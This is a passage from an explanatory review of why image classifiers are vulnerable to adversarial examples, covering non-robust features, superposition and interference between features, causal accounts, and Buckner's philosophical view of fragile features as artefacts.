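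On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, supervised learning from the non-robust version kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached on the original images. A diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images, kept only 14.1%. With the robust version, supervised learning kept 88.0% and the diffusion model kept 86.1%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even with the same architecture.

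Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular training method, not real features. The results show that a network's use of these features depends on its training task, but they don't contradict the claim that the features predict labels under P. Training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them.

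Their other finding is more damaging to the companion experiment. Supervised training on a robust version of CIFAR-10 gave accuracy of only 3.5% when AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The best of their robust data sets gave 18.9% under an L2 attack of size 0.5. They also report that ordinary choices about how to vary the training images make a large difference. So filtering the data can add some robustness, but far less than adversarial training does.

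### Many features in few dimensions

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with d activations has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. If an input activates features with strengths aᵢ along directions vᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature j is

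aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

Interference with feature j is the sum of the other features' activations, each multiplied by that feature's overlap with j. With 400 features in 80 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.1. If five other features are fully active and their overlaps have mixed signs, the interference is around 0.2, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who activates all 399 other features by 0.025, each in the harmful direction, adds about 1, as much as fully activating feature j would.

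Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task in which they could compute the true label after any change. Each input contains evidence for k classes, the label is the class with the most evidence, and the network must pass the input through a layer with m dimensions. When m equalled k, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the prediction also altered the true label. When m was a third of k, attacks succeeded, and their directions were close to those predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97).

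The same experiments suggest that adversarial examples may also transfer between networks because correlations in the data make the networks arrange their features in the same way. When the inputs were independent, different networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

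Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded, so overlap between class directions can't be the whole explanation. They claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but don't claim that it is necessary. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), likewise cautions that an attack formula alone doesn't show that superposition is the source of vulnerability.

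In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) consider the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

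For ResNet18, a real image network, they had only indirect measures of superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to represent a layer's activations with a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

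Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability came from superposition. The ResNet18 results could also arise if causation runs the other way, from robustness to less superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less superposition. Robust networks would then have less superposition even if superposition contributed little to vulnerability. The features that networks dropped interfered more on average than those they kept, which is consistent with either direction of causation.

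The two hypotheses are partly compatible. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment by saying that the small changes contain interfering combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. Fragility would then depend on both the feature and the network, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define it using only the feature, the data and the perturbation set.

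### Correlation and intervention

Schölkopf and colleagues approach the problem by distinguishing observing from intervening. The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not raise the birth rate.

An adversarial change is an intervention on the input. Under P, the animal in front of the camera determines both the label and any faint pattern in the pixels that goes with that kind of animal, so the pattern predicts the label. This correlation holds only for pictures produced in the usual way, and the attacker changes the pattern without changing the animal.

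This alone doesn't separate fragile features from robust ones, because painting antlers onto a photograph of a cat doesn't produce a deer either. The two differ in how large an intervention is needed, so the distinction depends on the choice of U(x). It becomes causal if we define the label as what a person would say on seeing the picture, because visible antlers can change that answer, while a pattern too faint to notice can't.

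The relabelling experiment tests part of this account by breaking the usual link between faint patterns and visible objects. The new network still learns from the patterns. Nakkiran infers that someone could make the same kind of small changes to training images, leave the correct labels in place, and cause a network to give shifted labels to 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, such as calling cats birds.

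These experiments support the diagnosis, but none tests whether a trained causal model resists attack. Schölkopf and colleagues note that learning causal relations often requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene. Adversarial training supplies interventions by altering images while keeping their labels, but only those in U(x). This may be one reason robustness within one ball transfers poorly to others.

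### Artefacts or regularities that people cannot see

It is unclear whether a model should use fragile features that predict labels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that some of these features may be artefacts, a third category besides real patterns and noise. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare in a photograph.

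An artefact can be both informative and misleading. When we approximate a signal that has a jump with a sum of smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Someone who knows what causes the overshoot can correct for it or use it.

Buckner relates the question to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", yet we expect emeralds to stay green. Goodman asked what justifies us in extending one regularity to new cases and not the other. He concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices.

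The threshold and parity classifiers raise the same difficulty, because a sample of even numbers gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The i.i.d. assumption avoids this difficulty by limiting new cases to further draws from P, which both classifiers get right. The difficulty returns with attacked inputs, which can be odd, because the classifiers disagree on odd numbers.

W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that evolution has shaped people to notice features that were worth tracking. This argument doesn't justify trusting features that people can't notice. But Quine also expected mature sciences to abandon intuitive similarity for whatever features make investigation most successful. Buckner speculates that protein folding is an example. The AlphaFold system beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins, perhaps by using complex patterns, spread along the whole molecule, that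 people can't grasp. Discarding such patterns could make predictions worse, but relying on them is risky until someone understands their origin.

The experiments on images give mixed evidence about that origin. Adversarial examples transfer between architectures, which suggests that many fragile features are more than quirks of one network, but they could still be artefacts shared by all networks trained in the same way. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between training methods. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes instead that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

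People may also see more of these patterns than the usual description suggests. Buckner cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a network had given to adversarial images. He suggests sorting fragile features into types and studying each type separately, so that researchers can decide which to keep.
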